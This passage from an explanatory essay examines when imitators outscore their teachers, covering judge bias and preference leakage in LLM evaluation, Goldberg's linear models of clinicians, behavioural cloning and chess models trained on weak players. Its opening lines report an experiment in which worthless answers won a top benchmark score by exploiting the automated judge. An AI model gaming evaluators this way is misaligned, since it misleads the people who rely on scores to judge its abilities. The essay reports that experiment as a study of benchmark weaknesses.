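These answers are worthless, so their entire score is evaluator error. Length control increased that error by almost 10 points because the text was short. The experiment proves that a top score on these benchmarks is not sufficient evidence of any ability, and that correcting a known bias does not protect a benchmark against unknown ones. It does not prove that ordinary models got their scores this way. A person reading the answers would notice the trick at once, and training a student on normal answers would not lead it to produce such a text.

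### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can also favour a student that was never trained on the judge's preferences. Ni and colleagues found that training on GPT-4's answers gave a win rate 9.63 points higher than training on a similar number of GPT-3.5's answers. They suggested that GPT-4's answers may be better training data, or that GPT-4 may favour models trained on its answers. The AlpacaEval leaderboard carried a warning about the second possibility.

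To measure this bias, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each teacher's answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. Each teacher also judged the students by comparing them in pairs. They ran the experiment with two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, neither of which had been through instruction training, since that might have included another model's answers.

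When the students were Mistral models, the winner on AlpacaEval 2.0 depended on the judge. GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged the same answers.

Li and colleagues summarize such results in a preference leakage score. For each student, they average the win rates from the two judges, then calculate how far the win rate from the student's own teacher is above that average, as a percentage of the average. GPT-4o's student has an average of 45.95%, and the 55.1% from its own teacher is 19.9% higher. Gemini's student has win rates of 63.2% from its own teacher and 44.9% from the other judge. Their average is 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% higher. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%.

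This score measures disagreement between two judges, but it cannot show which one is wrong. The two students' win rates add up to 100% under each judge, so the same 18.3-point gap produces both halves of the score. A biased Gemini and a fair GPT-4o could produce the same result as two equally biased judges. Results from the other pairs of judges suggest that Gemini's bias contributed most. Averaged over both benchmarks, the score was between 16% and 28% for pairs that included Gemini, and between −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, Gemini's judgments also showed the strongest bias towards its own student and Llama's the weakest.

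The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral as the student and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is itself a student of the judge, trained on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer is itself a student of the judge, trained on the same prompts | 19.3% |
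| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

The bias was strongest for models descended directly from the judge. It was almost as strong when the judge's traits passed through an intermediate model, so a developer's training data may carry the bias even if the developer never queried the judge. It was much weaker between models that shared only a developer.

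Copying a teacher's text also passed on more of the bias than learning from the teacher's choices. The score was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between answers for DPO. It fell to −2.7% when the students only had a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt. The smallest students showed the most leakage, and Li and colleagues suggest that these models mainly pick up features that recur very often, such as formatting.

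When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, so the teachers' influence was detectable. Much of the bias comes from the form of the answers. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their content, neutralizing style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing format cut it to 9.8%.

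AlpacaEval's developers had considered this kind of bias a minor problem. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Claude and Mistral both placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The two findings are compatible because those five models differed greatly in ability, while Li and colleagues compared students of similar strength, where a bias of several points can change the winner.

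### How a student can pass its own teacher

A student can outscore its teacher only if it shows the judge's favoured trait more strongly than the teacher does, or earns credit that the teacher doesn't get. The judge's bias alone is not enough. By the ceiling argument, an exact copy of GPT-4 would only tie with GPT-4, however strongly the judge favoured GPT-4's style. Li and colleagues compared students only with one another, so their results do not directly show a student outscoring its teacher.

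A student can outscore its teacher even if no one trained it to score well with the judge. The demonstrations may contain longer or more carefully formatted answers than the teacher gives on the benchmark, perhaps because people mostly share conversations they like. The student then writes that way all the time, and a judge that favors such answers picks it more often.

Leakage gives the student another accidental advantage when the judge and the teacher are different models. For example, when GPT-4 compared OpenChat with GPT-3.5, OpenChat may have gained from habits it had picked up from GPT-4's answers, as well as from the quality of those answers.

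Unlike imitation, optimization against the judge trains the student on the judge's preferences, or on a model of them. It selects whatever raises the score, including traits the teacher never had. Xwin-LM was trained with both imitation and optimization, so its 60.61% against GPT-4 is not a clean example of an imitator beating its demonstrator. The fairest test of imitation alone would compare the student with its teacher after imitation but before optimization, using a judge unrelated to either.

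### Bias in newer judges

The most capable judges in the 2026 comparison of fifteen judges did not favour longer answers, but bias towards related models is harder to remove. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured bias as how often the judge wrongly chose the side it was suspected of favouring, minus how often it wrongly chose the other side. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 when the judge was warned to be impartial, and 15.6 when it reasoned step by step. The best method estimated the bias from similar held-out comparisons and subtracted it, which left 7.3 points. Using a judge from an unrelated family is simpler, but such a judge can be hard to identify because developers often do not disclose whose outputs they trained on, and two models may be related through an intermediate one.

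Judges can also miss factual errors, which matters when a student has copied a confident style without the knowledge behind it. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) had people insert false information into answers and found that judges often failed to penalize it. The best of its 20 judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the answer that people preferred in 89% of pairs, but the test included only pairs in which people had rated one answer clearly good and the other clearly bad. Stronger judges have appeared since then, but the preference leakage experiments found the least bias on mathematics questions and more on programming and writing, so a developer who wants to know whether a student has really surpassed its teacher does best to use questions whose answers can be checked with a key or a test suite.

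## Linear models of human judges that beat the judges

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared imitators with their demonstrators on questions whose answers could be checked. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses and found that the formula was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician. This method is called judgmental bootstrapping, which Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. It is unrelated to the resampling method that statisticians call the bootstrap. In this literature, the "judge" is the demonstrator whose judgments the model copies, not the evaluator.

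### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg reanalysed data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The 29 clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The criterion was the patient's actual diagnosis, psychosis for 47% and neurosis for the rest.

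For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the 11 scores:

rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

The fitting procedure picks the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to the clinician's ratings. It does not use the actual diagnoses, so the formula only imitates the clinician. The task also looked unfavourable to such formulas. Meehl had chosen it because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot express.

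Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The clinicians averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. If the two groups of patients were the same size and their ratings followed bell curves of equal width, these correlations would correspond to about 61% and 63% correct diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they imitated, by up to 0.07, and the other four were at most 0.01 behind.

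The models also kept most of their lead on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat 72% of the clinicians, by an average of 0.02. Length and style could not have influenced the scores, because both the clinicians and the models gave only a number for each patient.

Even so, the evidence is weaker than 25 wins out of 29 suggests. All the clinicians rated the same patients, so the 25 wins are not independent. The diagnoses may also have favoured the models. Goldberg labels only three of the seven groups of patients "uncontaminated", which in psychology normally means that the test scores did not influence the diagnoses. The models were ahead in two of those groups, with 77 and 42 patients. In the third, with 181 patients, the clinicians averaged 0.20 and the models 0.13. When the three groups are weighted by number of patients,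 the clinicians were about 0.02 ahead overall.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgment. The framework treats the judgment and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues, which in this case are the 11 scores. One regression on the cues predicts the judge's ratings, and another predicts the true outcomes. Each regression leaves a residual, the part that its formula fails to predict. Four correlations then describe the situation:

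- Rₑ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the best linear prediction of them. It measures how predictable the truth is from a weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best linear prediction of those ratings. It measures how closely the judge follows a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two linear predictions. It measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
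- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It measures how much the judge knows about the truth that the linear formulas miss.

Suppose that the ratings and the outcomes are both rescaled to have a variance of 1. The linear part of the ratings then has variance Rₛ², and the residual has the remaining 1 − Rₛ². The outcomes split in the same way, into Rₑ² and 1 − Rₑ². Least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues, so neither residual is correlated with either linear part. The judge's accuracy therefore consists of two terms, one from the linear parts and one from the residuals:

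judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model of the judge gives only the linear part of the ratings. Without a residual, the second term disappears, and Rₛ becomes 1 because the model follows its own formula perfectly:

model's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Suppose a judge has G = 0.95, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.8. If C is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456 and the model's is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The judge's departures from the formula carry no information about the truth, so removing them raises accuracy. If C is 0.3, the departures add 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 to the judge's accuracy. The judge then scores 0.60 and beats the model, because removing the departures removes valid judgment along with the noise. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.24.

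If Rₛ is 1, the model copies the judge exactly and has no advantage, as the ceiling argument implies. Otherwise, regression removes the random scatter in the judge's ratings by estimating the average rating for each profile, much like lowering a language model's temperature.

Goldberg reported all four correlations, so the gain and the loss can be calculated separately. The table shows them for the average clinician and for a composite, the average of all 29 ratings of each patient. Rₑ was 0.46 in both cases.

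| | Average clinician | Composite of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the best weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Consistency with a linear formula (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Valid judgment outside the formula (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gain from following the formula exactly | +0.072 | +0.036 |
| Loss of valid judgment | −0.046 | −0.052 |
| Net effect of replacing judge with model | +0.03 | −0.02 |

For the average clinician, the loss of valid judgment cancelled almost two thirds of the gain from consistency. Averaging the 29 ratings into a composite had already removed much of the scatter, so a model had less inconsistency left to remove. The composite's accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for its model.

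These results are what one would expect if the models worked by denoising, but the residual may contain more than random inconsistency. A clinician might always apply a special rule to patients with one high score and one low score. If that rule is worthless, a linear model improves on the clinician because it is too simple to learn the rule, and this improvement comes from regularization rather than denoising. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking clinicians to rate the same profiles twice. Goldberg relied on earlier research in which linear formulas predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that most of the residual was inconsistency.

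Neither process corrects an error in the weights. A clinician who always gives weight to an irrelevant score passes that mistake on to the model. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model of several judges will preserve any misconceptions the judges share.

### How general the effect is

In a 1961 experiment that Goldberg describes, Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour. After training, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct values, and a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89. The experimenters had deliberately used a nonlinear rule to set the correct values, so the model did better than the person even though its form was wrong.

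In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the theory with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Armstrong also reports three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

The broadest evidence comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment*. The 2007 working paper collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their models, G·Rₑ, averaged 0.64. This gain of 0.09 is three times Goldberg's, partly because the tasks were more predictable, with an average Rₑ of 0.79 compared with Goldberg's 0.46. Inconsistency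 reduces a judge's accuracy more when the truth is more predictable.

The figure of 0.64 has two weaknesses as an estimate of what models achieve in practice:

- It describes the cases to which the regressions were fitted. Karelaia and Hogarth say that only tests on new cases can really establish a model's accuracy. In at least a quarter of their tasks, each person made about 25 judgments or fewer, which is very little data for fitting a formula. In Goldberg's group of 200 patients, the models' average lead fell from 0.05 to 0.01 when he fitted them to only 33 patients and tested them on the others.
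- About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments. When a study did not report C, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0, which they considered reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data. In such tasks there is little or no valid judgment for a linear model to lose.

Linear models left out more useful judgment when the judges were experienced. The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, and the models' advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise or had been able to learn the task. It was also smaller when people had to find or estimate the cues themselves. In those tasks, a judge may notice something the researchers never recorded, and a model fitted to the recorded cues cannot use it.

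Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, criticized earlier reviews for not properly correcting for problems such as measurement error. In a later talk, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) said that reviews without these corrections underestimate the success of bootstrapping, and that models were more accurate than both novices and experts.

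### The random-weights objection

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the same Oregon institute as Goldberg, questioned whether the judge's weights had much to do with the models' success. His talk *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* described several situations in which formulas with random weights did better than judges, and even better than models of those judges. The weights were random except for their signs, which were set so that a cue associated with a better outcome always raised the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that random weights beat human judges and that equal weights did better still.

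Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls such formulas "improper" linear models because their weights are not chosen by an optimal method. They work well because changing the weights often changes the predictions very little. Suppose two cues, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5. If one formula weights them equally and another gives the first cue three times the weight of the second, the two formulas' predictions still have a correlation of 0.96. In the lens model, G can therefore be high for almost any weights with the right signs, at least when the cues are positively correlated.

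Goldberg's own results include a formula of this kind, which adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. Its accuracy was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate clinician and 0.43 for the best model of a clinician. However, the formula had an advantage because it was actuarial, derived from data on actual diagnoses that the models of the clinicians did not use.

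If random weights do as well as a judge's, then denoising explains at most part of the imitator's advantage. The model needs only the relevant cues and the direction of each cue's effect, not the judge's particular weights, and researchers have usually supplied part of this by choosing the cues. They have also restricted the model to a weighted sum, which suits many prediction tasks. This restriction is a form of regularization, and it would help even a formula that was never fitted to a judge.

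But the clinicians' weights did matter in Goldberg's data. The models of the three most accurate clinicians scored between 0.39 and 0.43, and those of the three least accurate scored between 0.16 and 0.19, so the models had learned something that differed between clinicians. Some of the difference may simply have come from clinicians who gave a score a weight with the wrong sign. Camerer also compared bootstrapping with equal weights but did not specify general conditions under which either does better.

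### The clean-up effect

Around 1990, computer scientists began using programs to imitate people controlling machines. Their method, a form of imitation learning they called behavioural cloning, turned a log of a person's actions into explicit rules. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie (1990) applied it to balancing a pole on a moving cart and reported a "clean-up effect", in which the copy performed the task more cleanly than the person.

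Sammut, Michie and two colleagues found the same effect in a flight simulator in 1992. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports that three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers built a separate autopilot from each person's data because the pilots flew in different styles. They divided the flight into seven stages and had the learning program produce four decision trees for each stage, one for each control. A decision tree is a series of tests on the state of the aircraft, such as its speed and the angle of its nose, that leads to an action.

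Human pilots make unnecessary movements and then correct them, especially when their attention lapses. A tree that fitted the log perfectly would include branches that reproduced these movements. The researchers removed such branches by pruning, which cuts parts of a tree that contribute little to its accuracy. They pruned each tree more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest version that still worked. Bain and Sammut say that pruning appears to have removed the effects of the pilots' inconsistent actions, leaving a rule "which flies very smoothly".

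This is the same kind of denoising as in Goldberg's study, since each autopilot learned from a single inconsistent person. But the evidence is weaker, because Bain and Sammut report no measurements of how smoothly the pilots and the autopilots flew. Their autopilot also set each control to the average of several recent commands to make the controls change smoothly, so some of the smoothness would have appeared regardless of what the trees learned. The researchers also tested the trees in the simulator to decide how far to prune them, so the autopilots benefited from information that was not in the pilots' logs.

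Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997) reports that programs trained to copy people had "occasionally" outperformed them in every task researchers had tried, including operating cranes and flying simulated aircraft. In Bratko's own example, however, the program was less smooth than the person it copied. A student had learned to balance a simulated pole by pushing a cart left or right, usually pushing in the same direction for five to eight time steps before switching. The program learned from two recordings of the student, with heavy pruning to cope with noise. It balanced the pole well but switched direction about five times as often as the student.

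The controller's behaviour looked more like that of the standard solution from control theory than like the student's. The standard solution is a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The learning program also built its controllers from weighted sums of these four quantities, so the form of the model may have contributed to the controller's success, as it did with random weights.

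Early clones were also fragile. Bratko found that the method did not reliably produce a working clone, and that working clones often failed when the task changed. According to Bain and Sammut, a clone could fail completely in situations outside the range of its training data, because it had learned which actions to take with no representation of their purpose. A clone could therefore fly a familiar route more smoothly than the pilot it had learned from but handle an unfamiliar route less well.

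## Chess models trained on weak players

Goldberg's formulas and the flight-simulator autopilots each imitated one person. A model can also imitate thousands of people at once, and their mistakes may partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three small language models on the chess games of weak players. Two of the models played better than anyone in their training data.

Such a claim is easy to check in chess because regular players have a rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Under the widely used Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The training games came from Lichess, a free chess website. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the mean rating there was 1525 and that only 5% of players were below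 1000.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, and named them ChessFormer. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and kept only those of players rated below a maximum, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. ChessFormer takes a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It gets no board as input, and its training data include neither the rules nor the players' ratings.

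At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its top choice, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about the 1500 level. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap even at the lowest temperature.

### How reliable the ratings are

Each model played 100 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, at each of levels 1, 3 and 5. To rate these levels on the human scale, the researchers first had Stockfish play several hundred games against the Maia bots, which play people on Lichess and have ratings there. The three levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142, each plus or minus roughly 50 points.

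By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 5 points in those 300 games. The model capped at 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450, which corresponds to about 47 points. Neither chance nor the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings can explain such a large difference.

The conversion between scales is a more serious weakness. ChessFormer's rating comes entirely from games between programs, and a weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from a weak human. If ChessFormer does better against the weakened Stockfish than a person of the same strength would, its rating is too high. That could matter for the model capped at 1300, which leads by only about 200 points.

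The rule for illegal moves is less of a problem. ChessFormer had up to five tries to write a legal move and lost the game if all five failed. People cannot play illegal moves on Lichess either, so the extra tries give the model little unfair advantage. At a temperature near zero, a second try usually repeats the first. The rule mainly helps at higher temperatures, so it cannot explain why lowering the temperature improved the models' play.

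### From an average to a vote

Zhang and colleagues say that an imitator achieves *transcendence* if its expected score is higher than that of the best single demonstrator:

R(imitator) > max R(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is one of k demonstrators, and R is the expected score over the test prompts. In the chess experiment, each player is a demonstrator, so a model has to beat the best player in the data, not just the average one.

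Four propositions describe when this is possible. They assume that the imitator has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, and that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer a given prompt.

**Proposition 1** is the ceiling argument for a group, whose perfect imitator learns the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

p(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best one, so transcendence is impossible at a temperature of 1.

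**Proposition 2** concerns lower temperatures. Sampling at a temperature τ means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′|x)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the larger ones. As τ approaches zero, only the top choice remains. This is the output that the demonstrators as a group produce most often, so choosing it amounts to taking a vote among them. The proposition states that the imitator beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if this vote does. (The paper's own temperature formula is slightly different but has the same limit.)

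Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who plays a random move with probability ρ and the best move otherwise. If there are 30 legal moves and ρ is 0.9, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, and every other move has a probability of 0.03. The most probable move is always the best one, even though the demonstrator plays at random nine times out of ten. Models of a single clinician benefit from the same kind of denoising.

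Proposition 4 covers specialists, each perfect in one area and random in the others. Suppose there are five specialists, five equally common areas and 20 possible moves. In any position, one specialist plays the best move and the other four choose at random, so the best move has an average probability of 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24, and every other move has 0.04. Each specialist alone is right 24% of the time, as is the imitator at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature near zero the imitator is always right.

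### Independent and shared errors

The last two propositions rely on demonstrators spreading their errors evenly over all possible moves. Real players often make the same mistake, and then the vote results in the wrong move.

In one hypothetical position, 60% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among four other moves. In a second, 55% make the same tempting mistake, 35% find the best move, and 10% play some third move. The table shows how often an imitator of all these players would find the best move.

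| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 14% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to near zero gains 40 percentage points in the first position and loses 35 in the second. In a game with only these two kinds of position, the lower temperature would help overall if at least 47% were of the first kind. A model can therefore improve overall while getting worse in every position where most players share a misconception.

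The way ChessFormer chooses a move also does not exactly match the vote that the theory describes, because it writes each move one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players move the queen to one square, while 60% move a knight, split evenly among six knight moves. The queen move is the most popular, but a model that always picks the most probable character will begin with "N", for knight, and end up playing a move that only 10% of players chose.

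### Where ChessFormer's gain arises

To find out how a lower temperature helped, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, they also sampled 100 moves from it in the same position at a temperature of 1. They then used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each move.

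| Temperature | Average win probability | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.9% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lower temperature added 2.15 points of win probability per move on average. Most of this improvement came from a few positions with large gains, some over 5 points. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among the players removes most of their blunders.

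The model was still weak by an engine's standards. Even at the lowest temperature, about 70% of its moves differed from Stockfish's first choice. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed but are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

The researchers attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player involves more than random errors. As evidence, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They used normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every legal move equally often. Entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

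This evidence is fairly weak. Few positions after the opening recur often enough to measure, so the comparison leaves out most of the middlegame. Entropy also doesn't depend on which move is best, so in the first position above it would be the same if the move 60% of players chose were a blunder. Lower entropy therefore shows that stronger players agree more, but not that they share more errors. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever its training data. This would also explain why the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about the same level.

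Two other experiments give some support to the theory. In a simulation, five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test did not compare the models with the people whose text they learned from.

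### Do the Maia bots play above their level?

The Maia bots provide a separate test. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, each on 12 million human games between players in a single 100-point rating band. Maia 1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and Maia 1900 from players rated 1900 to 1999. Without searching ahead, each bot plays the move it predicts a human would be most likely to make, which works like a vote among the players in its band.

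In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that each bot plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

Maia 1100 seems to be between 100 and 340 points stronger than the middle of the rating band it was trained on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its blitz rating as 1487, and its Lichess profile showed 1459 in June 2024. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate experiment in which more than 2,400 people played a set of bots. Against opponents rated about 1100, the best-matching Maia performed at 1251.

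Maia 1900 shows no such clear advantage. Its Lichess profile gave a blitz rating of 1686 in April 2026, more than 200 points below the band it was trained on. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) also judged it clearly weaker than the players it imitates, except in extremely fast games. But it did better in the experiment with recruited players, where the Maia bots roughly matched opponents of their own level up to about 2100. Against opponents rated 2500, Maia 1900 had a performance rating of 2138.

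These figures disagree partly because they depend on the opponents. Both bots' Lichess ratings are fairly close to the site's average, while in the experiment each bot's performance was closer to the rating of the people it faced. We would expect this if rating differences predict results less strongly in games against bots than in games between people. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the benefit of imitating a crowd was clearly larger for the weaker band.

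A likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, while Maia does not. The vote removes many blunders in the weak band, where there is little calculation to lose, but fewer in the strong band, where more calculation is lost. The same trade-off determined whether a linear model beat the clinician it copied.

Results on chess puzzles, which usually require calculation, fit this explanation. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave three Maia bots 20,552 puzzles. When only complete solutions counted, Maia 1100 performed at a puzzle rating of 1336, Maia 1500 at 1362 and Maia 1900 at 1363. Maia 1900 learned from players rated 800 points higher than those Maia 1100 learned from, but its puzzle rating was only 27 points higher.

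Adding a search makes up for much of the missing calculation. Jacob and colleagues let the bots explore 50 continuations before each move, guided by the networks' own predictions. With the best settings, this improved the bots' accuracy at predicting human moves by 1.1 percentage points for players rated 1900 but only 0.2 points for players rated 1100. Allie, the bot built for the experiment with recruited players, imitates humans of any chosen rating. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at a rating of 2136 without search and 2528 with a search that took longer in difficult positions.

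Allie's results also allow a rough check of the propositions. When it imitated players of its opponents' level and sampled at a temperature of 1, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100, close to the tie that the ceiling argument predicts. When it imitated 2500-rated players against opponents of that rating, taking the vote by always choosing its top move raised its performance from 2136 with sampling to 2260, but did not replace search.

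### How often chess players share their mistakes

The Maia results also show that the vote does not remove all errors, and that many remain. Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured for free, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. The predicted move is Maia's top choice, so in these cases Maia would have made the same blunder. Maia could not predict blunders this often if they were scattered at random over all the legal moves.

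*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a million positions of this kind, found with Maia-2, a later network that learned from players of all levels and takes the player's rating as an input. In each position, Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher settings. A blunder here is a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. If Maia-2 predicts people accurately, a vote among weak players would produce the wrong move in all of these positions. The researchers selected the positions for this property, so the number does not show how common they are.

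In these positions, Maia-2's imitation of a weak player also understates what the network can do. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting, so the network encoded the threats even when it blundered. They then retrained only the final layer to choose the best move. On new positions, accuracy at the setting for players rated below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

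This is an example of latent capability, but the network had also learned from strong players' games. ChessFormer's training data contained no games by players above its cap, so the same explanation does not directly apply to it.

Many human moves remain hard to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the best current imitator, predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original bots on the same test. The similarly named ChessFormer is a different model. Some of the unpredicted moves are errors that differ from player to player, which a vote can remove. Others are equally good alternatives.

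### Selection and generalization

Voting is only one way an imitator can surpass every member of a group. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways. In *denoising*, different people's errors cancel out. In *selection*, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In *generalization*, the model combines facts that no one person knows all of.

They tested all three in the invented world described earlier, a knowledge graph in which 54,500 facts connect about 25,000 people, places and other things. The researchers kept the structure of a graph of real facts but had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the answers from earlier training. An expert's false belief is a fact with one name replaced by another of the same type.

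The denoising result described earlier came from experts who made independent errors and were all equally likely to write about any given fact.

Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those people rarely write about the subject. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 60%. If both write equal amounts about the two subjects, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% on both subjects.

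The imitator beats both experts here without any change in temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all demonstrators are equally likely to answer each prompt, and in this example they are not. The ceiling argument still holds for the group as a whole, since the imitator only matches its training text, where 78% of the answers are also correct.

Abreu and colleagues proved a condition that selection from two experts, a and b, must meet:

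E[ (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) ] > 0

r is an expert's expected score on a prompt, g is that expert's share of the training text on that prompt, and E is the average over test prompts. The expert who knows more about a prompt must tend to write more about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects. It would be zero if the experts wrote equal amounts.

In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different level of accuracy in each. An expert with accuracy s in a cluster wrote down any given fact from it with probability

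α·s + (1 − α)

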